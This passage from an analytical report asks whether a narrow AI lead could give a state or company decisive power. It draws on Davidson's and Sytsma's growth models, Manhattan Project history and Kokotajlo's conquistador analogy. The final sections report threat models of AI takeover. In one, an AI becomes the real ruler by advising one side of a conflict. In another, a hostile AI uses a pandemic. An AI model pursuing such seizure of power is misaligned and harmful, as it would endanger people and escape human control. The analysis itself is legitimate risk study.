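That removes much of the protection that slow adoption might seem to offer against a quick attack. However, they have another reason to doubt that a lead would last. They argue that building AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that hostile states can match the best systems within months. If they are right, the leader would have only those months to attack.

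Slow adoption would matter again after a successful attack. A state that wanted to rule its rivals would have to train forces to use the new weapons, occupy or supervise foreign territory and persuade officials there to obey. AI might help with all of these, but only after organisations had changed. The attacker could lose its advantage during those delays if a rival were still able to rebuild or retaliate, but it would have time to make the changes if it had disarmed every serious rival.

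## The case that a lead must first become economic growth

If AI made the leading country's economy grow much faster than all the others, that country could become too large for anyone to compete with. Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He thinks a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without acting aggressively or breaking any international norms. He calls the argument speculative, and he leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

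### How growth could widen a lead

If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, their relative size never changes. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country can already invest its output in machines, but it can't manufacture workers. If it could, more output would pay for more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would keep speeding up. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect a significant acceleration.

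He illustrates the idea with this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets the strength of the feedback. An economy that follows this equation grows at a rate of k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 60 and the follower with 40, and the leader's kY₀ is 0.05 a year. The leader then initially grows 5 percent a year and the follower 3.3 percent.

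| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, so it can only describe the years before some physical limit slows growth. The follower is on the same path, ten years behind. A ten-year delay matters far more when an economy doubles every year than when it grows by 5 percent a year.

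Davidson gives a similar example. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, a country whose economy is 50 percent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead. If both economies eventually doubled every two years, a 14-year lead would equal seven doublings, and the leader's economy would be 128 times larger.

### Why the leader needs half of world output

The example assumes that the two countries don't trade. Countries that trade extensively behave more like a single economy, and the United States produces only about a quarter of world output. If all other countries formed a trading bloc, the equation implies that the bloc would outgrow the United States. The United States couldn't bargain for a larger share either, because a threat to stop trading would be weak if its share would then shrink towards zero. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance needs more than half of world output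 before it can outgrow the rest.

He thinks the United States could plausibly produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would reach about 72 percent. The same increase would take China from 20 percent to two thirds. But Britain's rise took four centuries and ended at only 8 percent, so it is weak evidence that any country could pass half.

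An alliance might already be large enough. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 percent of world output, though losing even Australia would take the alliance below half. Its members would also have reason to distrust one another, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold an alliance together.

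A narrow lead in AI is therefore only the first step on this route. To go from a quarter of world output to half, the United States would have to triple its economy relative to everyone else's, and that change would be obvious in GDP figures.

### The costs of leaving the world economy

Even a country with more than half of world output would depend on others for essential goods. Chipmakers, for example, need machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output by two thirds. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and if its economy was doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. He thinks it more likely that the leader would withdraw from trade gradually or use its strong position to negotiate favourable terms.

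Under his equation, a leader that stops trading later recovers much faster. If the leader in the example stopped at the start, its output would fall from 60 to 20 and its growth rate from 5 to 1.7 percent. Through growth alone, it would need 40 years to get back to 60. An economy that had already reached 1,200 would recover from the same proportional loss in two years. It would therefore make sense for the leader to wait before it stopped trading, but waiting would give rivals more time to copy its technology.

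Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to his argument. He expects AI to be most valuable in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI system might teach German workers to build advanced robots in a German factory, and those robots would then build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether even a determined effort would work.

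### Resources in space and the case of a single company

Fast growth would end once the leader reached the limits of technology, and its rivals could then catch up, so even a country with 90 percent of world output might have only a temporary lead. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources that nobody yet owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that captured most of the rest would have a far larger economy than any confined to the planet.

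It is less clear that a country could become dominant this way in the first place. A country with 60 percent of world output might claim only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if others saw what was at stake. It would gain a larger share only if being first let it take nearly all of them.

Davidson also considers a single company, which would need a monopoly on the best AI and would have to use it to build more physical capital than the rest of the world has, which he puts at about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion of robots and factories and had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI matches people at all work, so he thought the company would probably fail. He later decided that the race should be timed from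 the end of a burst of rapid software improvement, when AI would be much more capable. He now thinks success is more plausible, though still unlikely.

### RAND's model of when a lead grows or fades

Davidson's equation makes larger economies pull ahead automatically. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks when a lead would grow and when it would fade. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models a leader and a follower that differ in four ways. They have AI of different quality (a technology gap, x), use it to different extents (a deployment gap, z), and have different amounts of computing hardware (h) and of other capital (c). He measures each gap as the logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so zero means that they are level. Together the gaps determine the difference in income per person, y:

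y = 0.3c + 0.7(x + z)

At first the leader has a head start, which then fades. After that, three equations give the yearly change in the gaps:

- Technology: λ₁x + β × min(z, h)
- Deployment: λ₂z + ρx − τ × max(z − h, 0)
- Hardware: λ₃h + μy

The λ terms describe how each gap would change by itself. A negative value means the gap shrinks as the follower catches up. At −0.14, for example, it halves in about five years. A positive λ₁ means better AI helps its owner develop still better AI, so the technology gap widens.

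The other terms link the gaps. Using AI widely generates data and experience that improve it (β), and better AI encourages wider use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ). If the leader tries to use more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage holds back deployment (τ).

When there is plenty of hardware, the lead fades only if λ₁ + λ₂ is negative and λ₁λ₂ is greater than βρ. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink on their own at 20 percent a year. Then λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though AI isn't improving itself.

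When hardware is scarce, the leader has to earn the money to expand. More income buys more hardware and allows wider use of AI, which improves the technology and raises income again. If other capital adjusts quickly, the lead grows when βμ is greater than λ₁(λ₃ + μ). If λ₁ and λ₃ are both −0.2 and μ is 0.05, β would have to exceed 0.6 for the lead to grow. A shortage of chips or electricity can therefore slow the leader at first but later protect it from a follower that can't afford to build as much.

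### What the simulations found

Nobody knows how strong these feedbacks would be, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and chose most of the values at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 1 for β and ρ. He varied the length of the head start and whether investment in other capital responded quickly or slowly to higher productivity. He measured extreme outcomes by counting the simulations in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

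| Head start | Capital adjustment | Lead fades | Lead grows, but to less than 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
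| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The lead faded in about a fifth of the simulations, however long the head start was. A longer head start mainly increased the size of the leads that did grow.

These shares depend heavily on the range chosen for λ₁, −0.30 to 0.50, so they are not probabilities. In this model, the lead grows whenever λ₁ is positive. Five eighths of the range is positive, so the choice of range ensured that about five eighths of the simulations would diverge. Sytsma based the upper limit on estimates of how much automated research could speed up software progress, but the limit also depends on his assumptions that half of that progress would matter to the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed would survive copying.

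Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap. Investment in hardware drove another 80, and feedback between deployment and technology drove only two. About 1,500 simulations would have had a negative λ₁, so only around 5 percent of those reached a 100-fold gap. In the model, a lead can become enormous without self-improving AI, but in most cases this doesn't happen within 20 years.

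Many of the other growing leads were small. When the gap widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. Sytsma still counts this as a decisive economic advantage because the gap keeps widening, but a leader in that position would be far from dominating anyone.

A 100-fold gap, however, requires extraordinary growth. If the two sides start level, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. In the simulations with self-improving AI that reached this gap, the leader took about ten years on average, which implies a growth difference of nearly 60 percentage points a year.

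### Whether the follower could stop it

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower acted once the leader was five times richer. In one strategy, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to build more computing capacity. In the other, the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

Even the strongest version of the chip strategy prevented a 100-fold gap in only 11.5 percent of cases against self-improving AI. When it failed, it delayed the gap by 1.3 years on average. It lowered λ₁ by 0.06, which usually left λ₁ positive. Without self-improving AI, the weak version of the strategy succeeded in 30 percent of cases, the medium version in 68 percent and the strong version in 93 percent. Keeping the leader out of other markets succeeded in less than 1 percent of cases against self-improving AI and in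 only 10 to 19 percent otherwise.

Acting earlier helped most against self-improving AI. The strong chip strategy then prevented a 100-fold gap about a quarter of the time. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength, but without self-improving AI, the strong chip strategy worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while strength made a large difference. The follower would also need something to withhold, so a country that made none of the chips or machinery the leader depended on could not use the chip strategy.

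### What happens if slow work limits growth

The main model assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour. In an appendix, Sytsma treats the two as imperfect substitutes. While AI does little of the work, using more of it adds less to the income gap. As AI takes over most of the work, the results approach those of the main model. He concludes that a decisive economic advantage would still be possible, though it might take longer or develop differently. He derives this from the equations and doesn't repeat the simulations.

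That result depends on an elasticity of substitution above one. At 0.5, the value in many of the earlier calculations, his formula for each worker's effective labour becomes A/(1 + A), where A is AI labour per worker, adjusted for its productivity. Raising A from one to infinity only doubles effective labour, so wider use of AI could widen the gap only up to a limit.

Better technology could still produce growth in Sytsma's model, because it makes all labour more productive. The model has only one good, so no industry's productivity stands still, as house-building's does in Coey's example. Sytsma acknowledges that differences between industries may be crucial, but the model omits them and therefore the Baumol effect, which is the main reason to doubt that AI would produce such growth.

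The formula for weak links gives a rough idea of how much they could limit this route. For AI to triple a country's output at an elasticity of 0.5, it would have to become infinitely productive at two thirds of all work. At an elasticity of 0.3, that share rises to 92 percent. A 100-fold increase would require infinite productivity at 99 percent of all work even at an elasticity of 0.5, though more investment would lower all these shares.

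A limit on growth would also change Davidson's result. Suppose that in the example of 60 and 40, neither economy could more than triple in size. The leader would reach its limit of 180 after about 13 years, when it would have 71 percent of the total. The follower would reach its limit of 120 in year 20, and the leader's share would return to 60 percent. The leader might disarm the follower during the years when its share was higher, but it would then be relying on military force.

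An earlier model, in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), suggests growth between these extremes. It compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool with one in which AI can work and do research independently. Independent AI raises average growth from 2.0 to 5.8 percent a year, and by 2045 the economy that has it is on average about 3.6 times as large as the other. If only the United States had such AI for those 20 years, its share of world output would rise from a quarter to about 54 percent, just enough for Davidson's argument. But a few simulations with extreme growth pull up the average. At the median difference in growth, 2.6 percentage points a year, the American share would reach only about 36 percent. This model, too, treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour and doesn't represent slow sectors separately.

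If slow sectors hold growth well below what these models allow, a lead in AI could make a country richer without letting it outgrow the rest of the world. Dominance would then have to come from a narrow lead in something like weapons or cyber operations. Neither Davidson nor Sytsma claims that growth is the only route to dominance. Growth would not be enough by itself either, since the United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and still can't dictate to the North Korean government. Sytsma accepts that an economic advantage would not automatically let the leader compel others, which would also depend on political institutions, deterrence and rivals' choices.

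## The Manhattan Project and the American nuclear monopoly

The atomic bomb is probably the closest historical match for a narrow lead. The United States built it in about three years for a small share of GDP. It was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it did not come to dominate the world. Real American GDP fell by about a tenth over those four years as wartime production ended, so growth figures did not reflect how much more destructive the country's weapons had become.

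### What the bomb cost

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). In its peak year it took 0.4 percent of GDP and 1 percent of federal spending.

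Federal spending was about 40 percent of GDP late in the war, so 1 percent of the federal budget was the same amount as 0.4 percent of GDP. The Congressional Research Service's peak year of 1946 is doubtful, because federal spending had dropped to about a quarter of GDP by then, and 0.4 percent of GDP would have been 1.6 percent of the budget. The data company Statista puts the peak of monthly spending on the project in mid-1944, so the most expensive year was more likely July 1944 to June 1945.

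Over the whole programme the share was about half as large, because spending started slowly and fell after the war. Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost* divides $1.89 billion by American GDP for 1942 to 1946 and gets 0.18 percent. That cost covers spending only to the end of 1945, and using the full $2.2 billion raises the share to 0.21 percent. By either measure the bomb was a modest part of the war effort. According to figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks.

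The Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the final cost was 15 times that. In February 1944 congressional leaders agreed to keep funding the project, although they knew almost nothing about it. A government with less money to spare might have stopped when the first estimate proved wrong.

### What the small share drew on

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to factories. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project separated the rare explosive form of uranium from the common one, had cost $1.19 billion by the end of 1945, or 63 percent of the total. Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium, took another 21 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, took about 4 percent.

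These proportions matter for Aschenbrenner's argument that automated researchers could produce a decisive military lead. If an AI had designed the bomb for free, most of the project's cost would have remained, though the AI might also have found a cheaper way to separate uranium.

The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, less than two years after large-scale construction began. Many workers came from companies that already knew how to build and run big plants, such as the chemical firm DuPont. Oak Ridge drew roughly 300 megawatts at its wartime peak, about 1 percent of the electricity the United States generated. Many of the dams that supplied it dated from the 1930s, when the government built them for other reasons.

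Some of what the project used never appeared in its budget. The electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge needed huge magnet coils, normally wound from copper. Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects* (2025) quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, recalling in his memoir that defence projects needed far more copper than the country could supply. The Treasury instead lent him about 13,000 tonnes of silver, worth more than $300 million, or about a sixth of what the project spent by the end of 1945. The government later took the silver back, so the accounts don't count it as a cost.

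The United States also needed a long-range aircraft to deliver the bomb. The B-29, which carried it to Japan, cost about $3 billion to develop and build, more than the bomb. The Army had ordered the B-29 for ordinary bombing, so its full cost should not be charged to the atomic programme. But a country without such a bomber would have had to pay for one or find another way to deliver the weapon.

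Wealth also let the United States try several methods at once, whereas a poorer country would have had to choose one. The Americans didn't know which would work, so they built two uranium plants at Oak Ridge for around $500 million each, a smaller third one, and the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

### The British, German and Japanese programmes

British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, before the American programme had properly started. But in 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, advised Churchill that Britain couldn't build the full-scale plant during the war without badly disrupting other production. At its peak, the American project cost about $0.9 billion a year. This was around 2 percent of British GDP, about half of which already went to the war. Britain sent its scientists to join the American project and didn't test its own bomb until 1952.

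Germany had excellent physicists and a larger economy than Britain's. In 1942 its army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and its researchers never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Germany spent perhaps a thousandth as much on nuclear research as the United States did. It spent far more on rockets, so a shortage of money can't fully explain the failure, and its leaders also misjudged what was possible.

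Japan's army and navy each ran a small programme, but neither got close to separating enough uranium for a weapon. In 1943 a group of scientists advising the navy concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, but that even the United States would probably not manage to build one during the war.

The British and Japanese cases support the view that building a decisive weapon requires a broad economy. The German case is more ambiguous because Germany never seriously tried to build one.

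### The Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. By later estimates its economy was between a quarter and a third the size of the American one, and the German invasion had wrecked much of it. Stalin gave the bomb programme priority even during the famine of 1946 and 1947. The programme used several hundred thousand workers, many of them prisoners. Most of the workers mined uranium or built plants.

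Espionage greatly helped the Soviet bomb program. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was essentially a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Stolen designs were not enough to produce a bomb, because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors. Hiroshima had also shown every government that a bomb could work, an assurance the Americans lacked when they risked $2.2 billion on theirs.

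The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States but built an atomic bomb by concentrating its resources, which weakens the idea that only the richest country can build such a weapon. It still had one of the largest industrial economies in the world, however. The Soviet case is stronger evidence against expecting a narrow lead to last. One American military study predicted that the Soviet Union would need eight to fifteen years to acquire atomic weapons in quantity, and a state that relied on such a forecast would have thought it had plenty of time.

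### What the monopoly bought

The United States had few bombs for most of its monopoly. There are two series of stockpile figures, the lower from the US Department of Energy (DOE) and the higher from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics.

| Year | Bombs, DOE | Bombs, Gartner | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
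| 1946 | 9 | 11 | Soviet troops leave Iran; Moscow rejects an American plan for international control of atomic energy |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | Communists tighten their hold on Poland and Hungary |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | Communists seize power in Czechoslovakia; the Berlin blockade begins |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | The blockade ends; the Soviet Union tests a bomb |

The two series may differ because they count at different times of year, which would matter when the stockpile was growing so quickly. The higher numbers overstate what the United States could have used at short notice. In early 1947 it probably had parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. In early 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one.

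In September 1945, air force planners estimated that the United States would need at least 123 bombs for a war against the Soviet Union. Groves thought that was too many. By the DOE count, the stockpile didn't reach that number until 1949, the last year of the monopoly.

The monopoly did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments across Eastern Europe. In June 1948 he cut the road and rail routes to the western half of Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air and sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces didn't shoot down the transport planes, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

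American atomic weapons may have made Stalin more careful about starting a war, but his country was also exhausted, and the Berlin airlift was succeeding. Iran is the most plausible case of atomic coercion. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum over the Soviet troops there, but historians have found no record of one. At most, the monopoly may have made Stalin somewhat more cautious, but it didn't persuade him to give up Eastern Europe.

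Secrecy may have made threats less effective. FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts that in 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, who had written the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The government didn't publish official figures for the period until 1993, according to FAS's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Not knowing the number might have led a rival to fear the worst, but Fuchs had passed on production rates, so Stalin may have had a better idea of the American arsenal than most senators did.

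### What an atomic attack would have achieved

In May 1949, a committee of two officers each from the army, navy and air force gave the American military chiefs a secret report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949). The committee estimated the effects of a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities over about 30 days. They assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because another study was examining the chances of delivery.

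Even on that assumption, they expected Soviet industry to lose only 30 to 40 percent of its capacity, and not permanently. As many as 2.7 million people would die and another 4 million would be injured or otherwise harmed. The attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. Soviet forces could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages, especially of fuel, would then slow them.

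The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war against Germany, ten times the committee's highest estimate of deaths, and still won. That makes the committee's prediction about surrender believable. The military chiefs accepted most of the committee's conclusions but warned that the psychological ones were only informed opinion.

Harmon and colleagues called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and thought that using it early would greatly reduce Allied casualties. But it had to be used alongside other forces, and the United States had cut its military from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million by 1947.

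Their estimate is a serious problem for Alexander's nuclear comparison, which assumes that a United States willing to use its monopoly would have won every conflict with Russia. In 1949 American officers doubted that the bombs alone would win the most important of those conflicts. Japan had surrendered after two atomic bombs, but by then it had lost its navy, was under blockade and had just come under Soviet attack.

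### Too few bombs, too short a lead or too little will

Some people wanted the United States to act before its nuclear monopoly ended. Early in 1946 Groves wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic facilities of any country it was not firmly allied with before that country could threaten it. Around the same time, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. The US government did not adopt either policy.

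*NSC 68* (1950), the National Security Council's secret review of American strategy after the Soviet atomic test, rejected an unprovoked attack on both practical and moral grounds. It judged that an atomic offensive alone probably wouldn't force a Soviet surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most of Europe and Asia. It also judged that most Americans would find such an attack morally unacceptable. Because both grounds weighed against attacking, the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

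Until about 1948, the shortage of bombs is enough to explain why the United States didn't dominate the Soviet Union. Even a ruthless president couldn't have disarmed a country that size with a dozen weapons.

That explanation gets weaker after 1949. By the DOE count, the American stockpile reached 438 bombs in 1951 and 841 in 1952, when the Soviet Union probably had a few dozen and no reliable way to deliver many of them to American cities. The United States still didn't attack, and it accepted a stalemate in Korea against China, which had no atomic weapons. Truman publicly rejected preventive war in 1950, and his government suspended a general who had told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites if ordered to. Unwillingness explains more of the restraint in these years, but American leaders still had reason to fear for Western Europe.

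The length of the lead mattered because building bombs took time. If the Soviet Union had needed until 1955 to build its first bomb, the United States would by then have had about two thousand, some of them hydrogen bombs far more powerful than those of 1945. It is uncertain whether the United States would have used them. American officials couldn't agree on what the end of the monopoly meant. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, army, navy and air force all dissented from the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb*, and they also disagreed with one another.

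The three explanations also overlap. A government set on domination would have kept its wartime workforce together and built bombs faster after 1945, so the small stockpile partly reflected unwillingness. On balance, the shortage of bombs best explains the first three years, and unwillingness matters more later. The short lead limited the time in which the United States could have had both enough bombs and the will to dominate. An AI that didn't share Truman's scruples would face one fewer obstacle, but it would still need enough weapons before its rivals caught up.

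### AI spending compared with the bomb

AI is already much more expensive than the Manhattan Project, whose cost of 0.4 percent of GDP people can cite as an example of how cheaply a state could gain a decisive lead. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, as *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculated from their October forecasts. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that most of the money is going to AI.

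American GDP for 2026 will probably be about $32.5 trillion. This rough projection starts from the 2025 level and assumes growth in current dollars slightly below the 6.2 percent annual rate for the third quarter in BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the latest official estimate. The four companies' spending would then equal about 2.2 or 2.3 percent of GDP, between five and six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. Meta, which plans to spend the least of the four, would match that peak share by itself.

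The comparison is imperfect because some of the data centres are outside the United States and some of the spending is unrelated to AI. But capital investment also leaves out researchers' pay and most of the cost of electricity, whereas the Manhattan Project's total included wages and running costs. The companies are also duplicating one another's work and expect to recover their spending from customers, while the bomb's only customer was the US government.

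A lead that costs this much is easier to see in the national accounts. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, or a little under 0.9 percent of GDP. The increase over the following two years equals about 1.4 percent of GDP. It adds less than that to measured output because statisticians subtract imported chips and servers, but the effect could still be visible before AI makes any other industry more productive. Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, and BEA attributes the acceleration mainly to investment and government spending. Investment includes much more than data centres, so these figures don't isolate AI's contribution.

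A government could still gain a lead cheaply by taking over systems that companies had already built, as in Kokotajlo's scenario. Its budget might then show only a small cost, much as Groves's accounts left out the value of the silver. But only a government with those companies on its territory could do this, and it would still have to pay for any weapons the AI designed.

The bomb therefore gives the narrow-lead position limited support. A country can acquire a revolutionary weapon for a small share of its income and without an economic boom, which counts against the claim that a lead must produce economic growth before it can give decisive power. But the case better supports the view that lasting power needs a broad economy, because that small share came from the world's largest economy and bought too few weapons to dominate a determined rival. Soviet records of what Stalin believed about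 the American stockpile, and about Truman's willingness to use it, would help show how much power the monopoly gave. For AI, the most useful evidence would be an estimate of how many factories, workers and months a state would need to turn an AI-designed weapon into an arsenal large enough to disarm its rivals.

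## Small forces against large empires: Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Even with the world's largest economy, the United States couldn't turn four years of nuclear monopoly into domination, but some sixteenth-century adventurers took over empires with a few hundred men. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses three of these adventurers to argue that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a large part of the world quickly. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro seized the Inca empire in Peru, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

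### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was responding to the view, which he attributed to Christiano among others, that nobody can take over the world without more power than the rest of the world combined. The three conquerors began with a tiny share of the world's resources and knew little about the places they invaded. They also fought their own side. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

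Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain part of the conquerors' success. But he doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He guesses that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts along the African coast.

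Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might not need superweapons or an army of robots to take over. It could advise one group in a conflict and gradually become the real ruler of the winning side. He presented all this as a non-historian's blog post based on Wikipedia articles.

### The size of the forces

Philip Hoffman, an economic historian at the California Institute of Technology, gives similar numbers for the Spanish forces. The table combines his and Kokotajlo's figures with the range of historians' population estimates, since nobody has credible GDP figures for the Aztec or Inca empires.

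| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans at the start | About 500 | 167 or 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | 75,000 to 200,000 in the final campaign | None at first, thousands later | Indian soldiers, rulers and pirates |
| Duration | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1507–1515 |
| Outcome | Spanish rule over the Aztec empire | Spanish rule over the Inca empire | Portuguese control of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz |
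| Population of the home country | About 7 million | About 7 million | 1 to 1.5 million |
| Population of the region attacked | 5 to 25 million | 4 to 37 million, most often 6 to 14 million | 75 to 150 million in India alone |

The conquests are remarkable for how little of Spain's strength they used. Spain itself may have had as many people as either American empire. Even so, Cortés needed more than he first brought. He started with 500 Europeans and had 904 in the final campaign. Since he had lost many men by then, more than 400 must have joined him along the way. Some came from the force sent to arrest him, and others came on ships that brought horses and gunpowder from Spain's Caribbean colonies.

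Portugal was tiny compared with India, but Albuquerque attacked ports and left the big inland states alone. He also achieved less than Kokotajlo claims. Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque completed his plan to control the region's trade by 1513. But Albuquerque failed that year to capture Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea, and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515. Muslim merchants kept using the Red Sea, and by mid-century they may have carried as much spice to the Mediterranean as the Portuguese carried around Africa.

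### Hostages and allies

Pizarro had no local allies when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. His men ambushed an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured Atahualpa (Hoffman 2015, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*). For months, the emperor's subjects obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner, so the Spanish could begin to use the Inca state without first defeating it. Pizarro collected a ransom of 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold, then executed Atahualpa.

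After writing his original post, Kokotajlo tested his ideas against a long narrative history of both conquests. He published his predictions in advance and scored them in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*. He found that the Incas knew nothing of what had happened in Mexico, while Pizarro had questioned Cortés in person, which supports his claim about experience. He was less sure that the Aztecs had been poor diplomats, and their knowledge of Cortés's movements impressed him.

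The historian Matthew Restall sees much less cunning in the story. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that seizing a local ruler was a routine Spaniards had developed in the Caribbean, so it does not show that Cortés or Pizarro was exceptional. He also doubts that Cortés controlled the Aztec emperor Moctezuma as completely as Cortés claimed. Cortés was writing to a king whose pardon he needed, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate.

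Restall puts much more weight on indigenous allies. By Hoffman's figures, Europeans made up just over 1 percent of the army that attacked the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. Most of the rest came from cities that hated Aztec rule, above all Tlaxcala. They saw this as a war between Mexican states in which they had recruited useful foreign allies.

Hoffman replies that the alliances are evidence of Spanish military power. The allies could not take Tenochtitlan alone, and they joined Cortés because his men could break the Aztec lines and let the more numerous allies through. The city stood on an island in a lake, so Cortés built 13 small armed galleys about 50 miles away, and his allies carried them to the lake in pieces. The galleys defeated the Aztec canoes and cut off the city's food.

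Hoffman persuasively explains why the allies joined the Spanish, since Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without defeating them. But he doesn't show that the Spanish could have won without allies. The galleys would have been useless if nobody had carried them to the lake. Spanish technology and the allies' numbers were complements, so a narrow lead in weapons decided the war only because a large army was already available to exploit it.

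### Disease

Matthew Barnett, who later wrote the case for broad automation with Erdil, objected that Kokotajlo had nearly left out disease, the main cause of the conquests in the Americas. Smallpox and other Eurasian diseases may eventually have killed 90 percent or more of the people there, who had no immunity. Barnett argued that a society suffering such losses can no longer organise its defence. In Africa, Europeans lacked immunity to local diseases, and they made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century. He thought this history suggested that a hostile AI system might use a pandemic.

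Kokotajlo answered that disease did not help Albuquerque. He also argued that a 90 percent fall in population would only reduce a disadvantage of 10,000 to one to 1,000 to one. He nevertheless qualified his conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least," but withdrew this caveat after reading three history books.

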